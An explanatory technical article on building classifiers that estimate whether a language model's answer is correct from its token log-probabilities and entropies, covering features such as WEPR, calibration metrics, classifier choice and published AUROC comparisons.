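# Training a classifier to predict whether a language model's answer is correct from its token probabilities, and how many labelled answers that takes

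## What does a correctness classifier work from, and how is it judged?

A correctness classifier is a small statistical model that estimates the probability that a language model's answer is correct. Many such classifiers use the probabilities that the language model computes anyway for the words it writes and the words it could have written instead, and do not check the answer against facts. People build them because checking answers by hand is slow and a fluent wrong answer can look just like a right one.

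### Probabilities, log-probabilities and entropy

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The model then draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so the distribution at each step depends on the question and everything written so far.

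A token's log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, as Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explains. It is 0 when that probability is 1 and negative when it is lower. For example, a probability of 0.9 gives about −0.11, and 0.5 gives about −0.69.

A log-probability describes one token. Token entropy describes the whole distribution at a step:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

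The sum is over all tokens in the vocabulary, and entropy is measured in bits. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. For Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open model with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the maximum is 17 bits.

In a three-token answer where only two tokens are possible at each step, the probabilities might be (0.9, 0.1) at the first and third steps and (0.5, 0.5) at the second. The entropy is then −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, at the first and third steps, and exactly 1 bit at the second. The mean entropy is about 0.65 bits and the maximum is 1 bit.

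Entropy is the same whichever token the model draws, as Moslonka, Garnier, Randrianarivo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*. Perplexity, another common score, depends on the tokens drawn, because it is *e* raised to the negative mean log-probability of those tokens. If the model draws the more likely token at the first and third steps, the three-token answer has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.405 and a perplexity of 1.35. If it draws the less likely token at the last step instead, the probability falls to 0.045 and the perplexity rises to 2.81, while the mean entropy stays at 0.65.

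Users can also set a temperature, a number that divides the logits before softmax and makes the draw more or less random. According to Moslonka and colleagues, OpenAI's service and the open-source program vLLM typically compute the log-probabilities they report from the raw logits, so temperature affects which text is generated but does not rescale the reported log-probabilities.

### What the top K tokens leave out

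A service that reports log-probabilities usually returns them for only the K most likely tokens at each step. The standard workaround is to compute the same sum over those K terms. Every omitted term is zero or positive, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

How much entropy is missed by counting only the top tokens depends on the step. Suppose one token has probability 0.6, another has 0.2 and twenty more have 0.01 each. The true entropy is 2.24 bits, but the top 20 tokens give 2.10 bits and the top five give only 1.11. The error is larger when the distribution is very flat. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely, the true entropy is almost 10 bits, but the top 20 terms add up to only 0.2, so the model looks more confident than it did at the (0.9, 0.1) step above. Anyone who has the list can detect this problem by adding up the 20 probabilities, which total only 0.02 in this case,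 and calculating the missing share.

Real distributions are seldom that flat. Moslonka and colleagues examined 180,000 tokens from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and found that the median probability missing from the top 10 was below 0.0001. Even if it were spread evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, it would add only about 0.003 bits to the entropy. But half of the steps have more missing than the median, and steps where the model is unsure are more likely to be in that half.

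Truncation also affects the token that the model drew, which may lie outside the list. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its main text interface, lists −9999.0 as the placeholder log-probability for such a token. One placeholder in a 100-token answer lowers the mean log-probability to about −100 and makes the perplexity meaningless, so careful users replace it before computing either.

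Services send the text of each candidate token along with its probability, but most classifiers keep only the probabilities, which loses further information whatever the value of K. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model split between "big" and "small" and one split between "big" and "huge". Only the first split puts the meaning of the answer in doubt, but if the probabilities match, the entropies do too, and no method that uses only these numbers can distinguish the two cases.

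### The learning task

For an answer of N tokens, the classifier's raw input is N × K candidate probabilities, K at each token position, plus the probabilities of the N tokens in the answer. An answer of 100 tokens with K = 20 yields 2,100 numbers. Developers usually condense these into features, such as the mean and maximum entropy. Each training answer also has a correctness label, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, from a person, a matching rule or another model, any of which can be wrong. Training adjusts the classifier so that its output, a number between 0 and 1, fits the labels as closely as possible. The trained classifier can then score new answers without labels.

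Each label marks one answer by one model as correct or incorrect. Another model may get the same question right when the first got it wrong. To build a training set from questions with reference answers, researchers therefore have to run the target model on the questions and mark its answers.

Plain mean entropy needs none of this work, but it is not a probability of being right. It is measured in bits, can exceed 1, and higher values suggest an error. The formula does not determine whether 0.65 bits means a 60% or a 95% chance of a correct answer. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) note in *Entropy Sentinel* that the scale of such raw scores can vary between models and subject areas, so a threshold that suits one model's algebra answers may not suit another's chemistry answers.

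Token probabilities also don't directly measure correctness. Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, including uncertainty about wording, so it can be high even when all the likely wordings give the correct answer. Conversely, a model can give nearly all its probability to a false statement. The figure of 0.405 for the three-token answer is a true probability, but only of producing that exact string. If a correct answer can be phrased in fifty ways, each phrasing may have a tiny probability.

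### Ranking and calibration

Researchers judge correctness classifiers separately on ranking and calibration. A classifier ranks well if it gives correct answers higher scores than incorrect ones. It is well calibrated if its scores match the share of answers that are correct, so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right.

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

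For calibration the common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups with similar scores, takes the gap in each group between the mean score and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − mean score_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over all answers, without grouping, where p is the classifier's score and y is the label. A lower Brier score is better, and both poor ranking and poor calibration raise it.

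Suppose a model has written ten answers, five correct and five incorrect, and three classifiers score them.

| Classifier | Scores | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 for all five correct answers, 0.85 for all five incorrect ones | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.8 for five answers, four of them correct; 0.2 for the other five, one of them correct | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.5 for every answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

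Classifier A ranks perfectly, since every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, but its probabilities are badly wrong. The answers it scores at 0.85 are never correct, a gap of 0.85, and those it scores at 0.95 always are, a gap of 0.05, so the average gap is 0.45. Classifier C is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Classifier B makes some ranking mistakes but is well calibrated, and it has the best Brier score of the three.

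Which failure matters depends on how the classifier is used. A reviewer with time to check 100 answers out of 1,000 only needs the answers ranked well, so A would work well. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro instead average the predicted probabilities over a batch of answers to estimate how accurate the model is on that kind of question. On the ten answers above, A's average is 0.90, but the true accuracy is 0.50.

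A's fault is easy to repair because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Any map that keeps this order leaves AUROC unchanged, and the right one can remove the calibration error. For A, such a map could move 0.95 close to 1 and 0.85 close to 0. Finding the map is called recalibration, and it requires its own labelled answers. No such map can improve C's AUROC. Good ranking and trustworthy probabilities therefore need different numbers of labels.

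Published ECE figures are hard to compare because ECE depends on how the answers are grouped. With groups 0.1 wide, A's two scores fall in separate groups and the ECE is 0.45. With groups 0.2 wide, all ten answers fall in one group, with a mean score of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.50, so the ECE drops to 0.40.

### How well untrained scores rank

An untrained score is a fixed formula that uses no labels, such as mean entropy, maximum entropy or perplexity. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tested these and others on questions in mathematics and science, using the 20 most probable tokens at each step. The AUROCs below come from three models on GSM8K (elementary word problems), MATH (harder problems) and OlympiadBench (competition questions in mathematics and physics).

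| Model | Score | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | Mean entropy | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| | Perplexity | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Ministral-3 8B | Mean entropy | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| | Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Mean entropy | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
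| | Perplexity | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.76 |

Most of these figures are well above chance, so the probabilities carry information about correctness. No formula is best in every case. For all three models, maximum entropy does better than mean entropy on MATH but worse on GSM8K.

The strangest result is perplexity's AUROC of 0.33 for GPT-OSS 20B on GSM8K, which means that correct answers tended to have higher perplexity than incorrect ones, the opposite of what is expected. Mean entropy ranked the same answers in the expected direction. Without labels, a user could not have known that perplexity was reversed for this model, but a few labelled answers would have strongly suggested it.

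Untrained scores did worse on factual questions. Goldshtein and colleagues took the mean, minimum and maximum of the token probabilities and log-probabilities in each answer, and kept the score that best ranked the answers in a separate labelled set. Across three open models and three sets of factual questions, the AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.67. For an 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3 model that both groups tested, it was 0.59 to 0.65 on the factual questions, compared with 0.67 to 0.77 for perplexity on the mathematics and science questions in the table. The prompts and labelling also differed, so the type of question may not explain the whole gap.

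### Which services still expose log-probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, can read the probability of every possible next token at each step. Users of commercial services depend on the provider for token probabilities, and in 2026 that access has narrowed for the newest models.

OpenAI lets users of some models request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. In *Using GPT-6*, it tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from a request unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer that setting, so a classifier cannot work with them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so a classifier can work with them, but only when they answer without reasoning.

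OpenAI's models have not always returned as many alternative tokens as the documented limit allows. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the chosen token but failed with a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 and an error from GPT-5.4 mini.

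Google introduced the feature on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025, with 1 to 20 alternatives per step. The settings still appear on Google's *GenerationConfig* reference page, which does not list the models that support them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt was told that log-probabilities are "no longer returned for 3.X models" and that this is intended. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reports that requests that had worked until that day began failing with an error message, which would have stopped any classifier that relied on those requests.

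These limits affect which models researchers test. The experiments by Moslonka and colleagues and by Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters. Goldshtein and colleagues also included one closed model, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI plans to shut down on January 14, 2027.

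## How are token probabilities turned into a probability that the answer is correct?

Building a correctness classifier takes seven steps: generate answers with the target model, store the log-probabilities, label each answer, compute features, split the data by question, fit the classifier and test it on new questions. Fitting the classifier takes little computing time. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026), running a model with 2 billion parameters over about 99,000 questions took six GPU-hours, while fitting a linear classifier to the stored results took less than two minutes. That classifier used the model's internal activations instead of its token probabilities, but the steps are the same.

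### From questions to labelled answers

The developer starts with questions that have reference answers and runs the target model on them, with the same prompt and settings as in real use. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro warn that changing the temperature, length limit, prompt or answer format can shift the entropies even if the model's ability stays the same, and they advise retraining the classifier after such a change. Temperature may matter less than the others. When Moslonka and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0.6 for one model, Falcon-3-10B, the AUROC changed by less than 0.01.

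If a service reports log-probabilities only for new text, the developer has to save them while the model writes. With an open-weight model, the developer can recompute each token's probability later by feeding the finished answer back into the model.

Labelling usually means comparing each answer with a reference answer. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, counted an answer to a question as correct if its Rouge-1 score, a measure of shared words, was at least 0.3. Alves and Vermeersch used a stricter rule for SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. The answer had to contain a reference answer or score at least 0.8 on a similar measure of overlap. Moslonka and colleagues used another language model, Gemma-3-12B, to decide whether the answer and the reference meant the same thing. Human annotators also compared 1,333 answers with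 their references, and their judgments matched the model's on 95.7% of them.

The features also depend on which tokens they cover. Alves and Vermeersch had their model write a short answer and a detailed answer in separate fields of a fixed format. The mean log-probability had an AUROC of 0.80 when taken over the short answer's tokens, but only 0.64 over the whole output, which included the detailed answer and formatting symbols. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro instead use every token of a worked solution, which makes more sense for mathematics, where one wrong step can make the final answer wrong.

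The training and test sets must be split by question. Suppose the target model answers each question five times and the developer puts a random fifth of the answers in the test set. For nearly every test answer, the training set will then contain another answer to the same question, often with the same label and similar probabilities. A flexible classifier can do well on this test by matching answers to the same question, but it will do worse on new questions. Moslonka and colleagues therefore kept all answers to a question in the same set. *Reverse Probing* (2026), which looks for unsupported words in summaries of clinical text, splits by case for a similar reason, using 80% of cases for training and 20% for testing.

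Duplicate questions can undo this precaution. Alves and Vermeersch computed a hash, a short code that is the same for identical texts, from each question and its passage, then merged the repeated rows they found: 166 in the SQuAD training data and 29 in the validation data. They also set aside 15% of the training answers for choosing the classifier's settings, so that the final test didn't influence that choice.

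Before fitting the classifier, developers often standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both numbers should come from the training answers alone.

Many developers also give the rarer class more weight, which distorts the probabilities. If 80% of the training answers are correct, balanced weights make each incorrect answer count four times as much as each correct one. In a group of answers with identical features, 80% of them correct, the two classes then carry equal total weight, so the classifier outputs 0.5 instead of 0.8. The probabilities come out too low, although the ranking of the answers may hardly change.

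Alves and Vermeersch trained a classifier with class weights, and it had an ECE of 0.22 on data where 81% of answers were correct. The weights contributed to this error, and so did the training labels, which were stricter than the validation labels because most training questions had only one reference answer and the validation questions had several. Platt scaling, which recalibrates probabilities by fitting a sigmoid curve with two parameters, cut the ECE to 0.006.

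### Features that summarise an answer

Simple classifiers need a fixed number of inputs, but answers differ in length, so developers condense the token probabilities into summary statistics. Two works from 2024 set the pattern that later ones follow.

Quevedo, Rivas and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation*, used only four features:

- the lowest probability of any token in the answer
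- the mean probability of the tokens in the answer
- the largest gap, at any step, between the probability of the likeliest token and that of the token in the answer
- the smallest gap, at any step, between the probabilities of the likeliest and the least likely tokens in the vocabulary

In a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the least likely one has a probability of almost zero, so the fourth feature is almost equal to the most likely token's probability at the step where that probability was lowest. The third feature would always be zero if the probabilities came from the model that wrote the answer and that model always picked its most likely token. It was useful to Quevedo and colleagues because they took the probabilities from a second model, such as GPT-2 or BART, which they fed the finished answer token by token.

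Quevedo and colleagues trained on HaluEval, a collection of correct and "hallucinated" texts, with 2,000 training examples and 18,000 test examples for each of three tasks. On summaries the best accuracy was 98%. But a classifier using GPT-J's token probabilities reached 99% even when GPT-J wasn't given the document being summarised. Nobody can tell from a summary alone whether it is faithful to its source, so the classifier had probably learned to recognise how the false summaries were produced. Quevedo and colleagues also suspected such a pattern in the data. A developer can avoid this particular problem by training on mistakes that the target model made by itself. On another collection, of short true and false statements, their classifiers' accuracy was between 38% and 57%, where guessing gives about 50%.

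Liu and colleagues computed ten features from the answer:

- the maximum, minimum, mean and standard deviation of the token entropies
- the same four statistics for the negative log-probabilities of the tokens in the answer
- the mean and standard deviation of the probabilities of those tokens

They then computed the same ten features from the prompt, by measuring how predictable each word of the question was given the words before it, for a total of twenty. A service that reports log-probabilities only for the text it generates can supply only the first ten. Losing the other ten may matter little, because when Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on features of the question alone, those features did not carry enough information about whether the answer was right.

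For multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter, the classifier used just five features: the probabilities of the four letters, sorted from highest to lowest, and the entropy of those probabilities.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro extended the idea in *Entropy Sentinel* to seventeen features, all from the answer and all computable from the 20 likeliest tokens at each step. Ten describe the distribution of the token entropies:

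- the mean, maximum and standard deviation
- the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles
- the skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the kurtosis, which measures how heavy its tails are

The eleventh is the total entropy over the answer. The other six use the tokens the model sampled: the mean, maximum and sum of their negative log-probabilities, the length-normalised probability of the answer, the minimum token probability and the perplexity.

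Some of these features are the same measurement on different scales. Perplexity and the mean negative log-probability rank answers identically, and the length-normalised probability gives the same ranking in reverse. The minimum token probability and the maximum negative log-probability also give the same ranking in reverse order. The seventeen features therefore give only fourteen different rankings, if a ranking and its reverse count as one.

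Using this many scores is a hedge, since no single score is best in every case. For Phi-3.5-Mini on MATH, the 10th percentile of entropy had the highest AUROC, 0.82, although it describes the steps where the model was most certain. For GPT-OSS 20B on the same questions, total entropy reached 0.91, much higher than mean entropy. Total entropy is the mean multiplied by the number of tokens, so it also reflects the length of the output.

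Newer methods still rely on such averages. *ChainUQ* (2026) feeds a logistic regression features of a model's reasoning along with the average gap between the two highest token probabilities. Summary statistics discard the order of the tokens, so some researchers train networks on the full sequence instead.

### A weight for each probability rank

Mean entropy adds up the contributions of the K most likely tokens with equal weight. Moslonka and colleagues instead learn a separate weight for each rank, from the most likely token to the Kth. They call an answer's mean entropy its entropy production rate, and the learned version the Weighted Entropy Production Rate (WEPR).

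Let pₖⱼ be the probability of the token with rank k at position j of the answer. Its contribution to the entropy is

sₖⱼ = −pₖⱼ log₂ pₖⱼ

The rank is what counts here, whether or not the model drew that token. For each rank there are two features, the mean and the maximum of the contribution over the N positions in the answer:

mₖ = (1/N) Σⱼ sₖⱼ

Mₖ = maxⱼ sₖⱼ

The mean captures general hesitation. The maximum is there because a single uncertain token, such as a date or a name, can be the one that makes the answer wrong, and in a long answer the mean would dilute it. The score is a weighted sum of these features plus a constant:

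WEPR = β₀ + Σₖ βₖ mₖ + Σₖ γₖ Mₖ

The sigmoid function σ turns it into a probability that the answer is correct:

σ(WEPR) = 1 / (1 + e^(−WEPR))

A WEPR of 0 gives 0.5, a WEPR of 2 gives 0.88 and a WEPR of −2 gives 0.12.

If all the βₖ equal the same negative number and all the γₖ are zero, WEPR is mean entropy with its sign reversed, stretched and shifted to fit a probability scale. Training can therefore arrive at plain mean entropy. With enough labels, any gain over mean entropy comes from weighting the ranks differently and adding the maxima.

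Training looks for the weights that minimise the logistic loss over the labelled answers, where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

Loss = −Σ [Y ln σ(WEPR) + (1 − Y) ln(1 − σ(WEPR))]

A correct answer adds 0.11 to the loss if its score is 0.9, but 2.30 if its score is 0.1. Confident mistakes therefore add much more to the loss, so training pushes the scores towards the observed frequencies of correct answers.

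This is the standard form of the loss. The paper prints σ(1 − WEPR) in the second term instead of 1 − σ(WEPR). This is probably a misprint, because Moslonka and colleagues describe their objective as a logistic regression loss, but copying it into code would bias the probabilities upwards. For a group of answers with identical features, half of them correct, the standard loss is lowest when σ(WEPR) is 0.5, while the printed version is lowest when it is 0.62.

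The classifier has K weights for the means, K for the maxima and one constant, for a total of 2K + 1 parameters. Moslonka and colleagues compared methods at K = 15, so their classifier had 31 parameters. Computing one score took about 80 microseconds. For most of the target models they tested, their classifier ranked answers better than both plain mean entropy and a classifier built on the method of Quevedo and colleagues.

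### A worked example

Suppose a model gives a two-token answer and the service returns the two most likely tokens at each step. At the first step, their probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10. At the second, they are 0.50 and 0.25, with the remaining 0.25 spread over tokens the service does not report. The weights below are invented, and the constant β₀ is 3.

| | Likeliest token | Second likeliest token |
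|---|---|---|
| Contribution at step 1 | 0.137 | 0.332 |
| Contribution at step 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Mean | 0.318 | 0.416 |
| Maximum | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Invented weight on the mean | −1 | −2 |
| Invented weight on the maximum | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The score is

WEPR = 3 − (1 × 0.318) − (2 × 0.416) − (0.5 × 0.500) − (1.5 × 0.500) = 0.85

and σ(0.85) = 0.70, so the classifier puts the chance that the answer is correct at 70%. If the second step had been as certain as the first, WEPR would have been 1.63 and the probability 84%.

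The maxima matter more in longer answers. If a ten-token answer has nine steps like the certain one above and one like the uncertain one, WEPR is 1.13 and the probability is 76%. That score is 0.50 lower than it would be with ten certain steps. The maxima account for 0.43 of the difference and the means for 0.07.

Two different probabilities can give the same entropy contribution. At the second step in the table, probabilities of 0.50 and 0.25 both contribute exactly 0.5 bits. The contribution rises with the probability up to about 0.37, where it reaches 0.53 bits, and then falls to zero at a probability of 1. A contribution of 0.5 bits from the most likely token could therefore come from a probability of either 0.50 or 0.25, and the classifier can only distinguish them by using the other ranks. This ambiguity disappears from the third rank down, because the third most likely token can't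 have a probability above one third, which is below 0.37.

Applying the β weights to the contributions at one position gives a score for a single token, which a program can use to colour doubtful words while the model is still writing. The sigmoid of this score measures confidence, because training links high values to correct answers. Moslonka and colleagues call it a risk of hallucination, but the risk is 1 minus that value. The sigmoid is not a calibrated probability, since every training label applied to a whole answer and the token score leaves out the maxima. In a test of 334 samples, each judged by at least three people, the majority accepted the token scores as reasonable 78% of the time.

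### How many ranks to keep

A larger K captures more of the distribution but adds two weights per rank, all of which must be estimated from the same limited set of labels. About ten ranks seem to be enough. The probability outside the top ten is usually negligible, and Moslonka and colleagues found that for several models the AUROC levels off at a K of about 8 to 10. The AUROC result matters more to a developer, because a more complete entropy is useful only if it helps separate correct answers from incorrect ones. With K = 10, the classifier has 21 parameters instead of 31.

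Those results come from short factual answers. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro studied long solutions in mathematics and science, and found little difference between features computed from the top 20 tokens and from the whole vocabulary. They did not look for the smallest K that would be enough. On this evidence, the limit of 20 that OpenAI and Google set has little effect.

### Which classifier to use

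WEPR is a logistic regression, the simplest of the three kinds of classifier in common use. The other two, random forests and small neural networks, can represent more patterns, but they also fit noise in the training data more easily.

Logistic regression adds up the features with fixed weights and passes the sum through a sigmoid. A rise of one bit in maximum entropy shifts the sum by the same amount, whatever the other features are. One very uncertain token may be a bad sign in a two-word answer but harmless in a long derivation, and logistic regression can capture this only if the developer adds a feature that combines maximum entropy with answer length. But it needs only 5 parameters for the features of Quevedo and colleagues, 18 for those of Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, and 21 for those of Liu and colleagues.

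Even so, it can overfit. With the 30 features of WEPR at K = 15, it can almost always separate 31 training answers perfectly, even if the labels came from coin tosses. The weights then grow without limit during training, and the scores approach 0 or 1. The standard remedy is regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Moslonka and colleagues used none, but they intended their method for data sets of hundreds to thousands of answers, which gives at least several answers per weight.

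A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, each grown on a different random sample of the training data. A tree sorts answers into groups by a series of thresholds, for example first by whether maximum entropy exceeds 2 bits and then by whether total entropy exceeds 40. For a new answer, it outputs the fraction of training answers in the same group that were correct. Because a later threshold applies only to answers on one side of an earlier one, a forest can treat an uncertain token differently in a short answer than in a long one, without a feature built for that purpose.

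The trees in a forest split on thresholds, so only the order of a feature's values matters. Perplexity and mean negative log-probability rank answers identically, which makes them interchangeable for a forest, but a logistic regression can use the difference in scale.

Depth controls how much a tree can overfit. A tree with no depth limit can keep splitting until each group holds a single answer, and then it just reproduces the training labels. Liu and colleagues used 100 trees with a maximum depth of 4 for their twenty features, so no tree could form more than 16 groups. With 200 training answers, 16 groups would hold about 12 answers each on average.

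A neural network passes the features through layers of simple units and can approximate almost any smooth relationship between features and correctness, including those that depend on combinations of features. The drawback is the number of weights to train. Quevedo and colleagues trained a network with two layers of 512 units, which has about 266,000 weights for four features. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tried much smaller networks, with at most 20 units per layer, and stopped training early to limit overfitting.

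In experiments by Quevedo and colleagues, the network often beat logistic regression. With GPT-J's probabilities, it classified 98% of summaries correctly, compared with 90% for logistic regression. But the classifier didn't need the source document for this task, so some of the network's advantage may come from fitting quirks of the data more closely. On question answering with BART's probabilities, the network scored 95% and logistic regression 94%.

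On general user queries, with 500 training examples, the network put almost every answer in the larger class. Its accuracy was 81%, but its F1 score, which measures how well it found the smaller class, was 1%. Logistic regression also reached at most 81% accuracy, about what always choosing the larger class would achieve. Retraining the network on 500 examples of each class did not solve the problem.

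A similar failure appears in *Minority Sentinel* (2026), a method for deciding when to overturn the majority vote of a group of debating language models. It compared six classifiers on the same small set of features. A random forest reached an AUROC of 0.75, logistic regression 0.73, and a neural network 0.51, which is barely better than guessing. The task differs slightly from judging a single answer, but a small sample affects an overly flexible network in the same way in both.

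Memoli Buffa and Del Corro made the broadest comparison of classifiers, across nine target models and hundreds of combinations of training data. They measured how far the average predicted probability was from the true accuracy on new sets of questions. The median error was 0.11 for random forests, 0.12 for logistic regression and 0.15 for neural networks. Using one feature instead of seventeen raised the median error only from 0.11 to 0.14. These errors are for whole sets of questions, so they do not show which classifier ranks individual answers best.

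For a developer with a few hundred labels, this evidence favours logistic regression or a shallow forest, and it matters little which of the two they use. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro found that the choice of training questions matters more than either the classifier or the features.

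## How much better is a trained score than plain entropy?

A score trained on labelled answers usually ranks answers a little better than plain mean entropy, and sometimes much better. In the experiments below, the change in AUROC ranges from about zero to 0.09. The gain depends on how a method uses its labels. No number of labels helps with errors that the model makes as confidently as its correct answers.

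### WEPR against mean entropy

Moslonka and colleagues compared WEPR with mean entropy on the same answers, computing both from the 15 most likely tokens at each step. The answers were sampled at a temperature of 1 from four open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters, using questions from TriviaQA, a large collection written by trivia enthusiasts.

They also tested two rival methods. HalluDetect, their name for Quevedo and colleagues' classifier, trains on labelled answers, as WEPR does. SelfCheckGPT uses no labels and has the target model generate ten answers to the same question, then measures how consistent they are.

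| Target model | Mean entropy | SelfCheckGPT | HalluDetect | WEPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.746 | 0.790 | 0.787 | 0.820 |
| Falcon-3 10B | 0.754 | 0.701 | 0.790 | 0.841 |
| Phi-4 14.7B | 0.782 | 0.714 | 0.838 | 0.854 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.814 | 0.811 | 0.861 | 0.858 |

WEPR's AUROC was 0.044 to 0.087 higher than mean entropy's. For Falcon-3, if one correct and one incorrect answer are picked at random, mean entropy ranks them in the wrong order 24.6% of the time, and WEPR 15.9% of the time. Across the four models, WEPR made between a quarter and a third fewer of these mistakes. It also ranked answers better than mean entropy on question sets outside its training data.

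HalluDetect, which uses quite different features from WEPR, gained 0.036 to 0.056 over mean entropy, and it was slightly ahead of WEPR on Ministral. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on labels, and less of it from WEPR's particular features.

SelfCheckGPT clearly beat mean entropy for only one of the four models, and it took at least ten seconds per score, roughly a hundred thousand times as long as the other methods. These times exclude the time spent labelling answers, which only the two trained methods need.

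The comparison omits maximum entropy, an obvious untrained baseline. WEPR uses maxima as well as means, so some of its gain could come from the maxima rather than the learned weights.

### Smaller gains in 2024

Liu and colleagues had already measured what training adds when the features are only probabilities and entropies. They trained a random forest on the twenty features described earlier and compared it with each feature used alone, such as mean or maximum entropy. Each cell below gives the AUROC of the best single feature, then that of the forest. CoQA consists of questions about a given text, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

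| Task | Gemma-7B | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.862 → 0.866 | 0.773 → 0.811 | 0.853 → 0.861 |
| CoQA | 0.725 → 0.737 | 0.603 → 0.667 | 0.716 → 0.737 |
| Translation | 0.811 → 0.829 | 0.712 → 0.724 | 0.729 → 0.724 |
| MMLU | 0.742 → 0.776 | 0.698 → 0.698 | 0.791 → 0.793 |

The forest's median gain over the best untrained score was 0.012, and in one case it did slightly worse. But this comparison favours the untrained scores, because you only learn which one is best after testing them. For LLaMA2-7B on TriviaQA, one of the likelihood scores reached only 0.565, compared with 0.773 for mean entropy. The forest was never more than 0.005 below the best untrained score, so training protects against choosing a bad formula.

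Liu and colleagues describe their supervised approach as an upper bound for all unsupervised methods. The bound holds for any score among the classifier's features if the classifier is flexible enough and has unlimited labels. With limited labels it can fail, as it did for LLaMA3-8B on translation.

### The Calibrated Entropy Score

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, May 2026) uses labels differently. Its Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) compares the entropies in a new answer with those in the same model's correct answers.

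The developer first collects answers and has a judge mark each one as correct or incorrect. The developer then discards the incorrect answers and pools the token entropies of the rest. The pool defines a function F, where F(z) is the share of pooled tokens with an entropy of z or less. The score of a new answer depends on its mean entropy h̄ and its maximum entropy h_max:

CES = √(F(h̄) × F(h_max))

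Suppose 75% of the tokens in the pool have an entropy of at most 0.65 bits and 90% have at most 1 bit. An answer with a mean entropy of 0.65 bits and a maximum of 1 bit then gets a score of √(0.75 × 0.90) = 0.82. A high score means that the answer's entropies are high compared with those in correct answers. This suggests an error, but the score is not a calibrated probability of one, despite its name.

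Villani and colleagues also tested a version without labels, which pools the tokens of all answers, right and wrong. They ran both versions on 80 combinations of ten models and eight question sets, usually with about 500 answers each. Six models were open, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and four were OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. A language model labelled the answers right or wrong.

The labels made no useful difference. The median AUROC was 0.653 with or without them, and 0.652 for plain mean entropy. Compared combination by combination, the unlabelled version beat mean entropy by a median of 0.007, a small but statistically significant difference. It beat the labelled version in 79% of combinations, though typically by less than 0.001.

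Villani and colleagues then deliberately corrupted the labels. When they replaced half of the pool with tokens from incorrect answers, the median AUROC went from 0.6531 to 0.6533. When they flipped half of the labels at random, which makes the labels no better than chance, the median AUROC was 0.6530.

This follows from the formula, because F never falls as entropy rises. If one answer has both a higher mean and a higher maximum than another, its CES is at least as high, whatever the pool contains. The pool can change the order of two answers only when one has the higher mean and the other has the higher maximum.

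Even for those pairs, labels barely change F, because correct and incorrect answers have similar token entropies. Villani and colleagues measured the largest gap between the two cumulative entropy curves and found a median of 0.10. The median share of incorrect answers was 27%. If those answers supply 27% of the tokens, including them shifts F by at most 0.27 × 0.10, or about 0.03.

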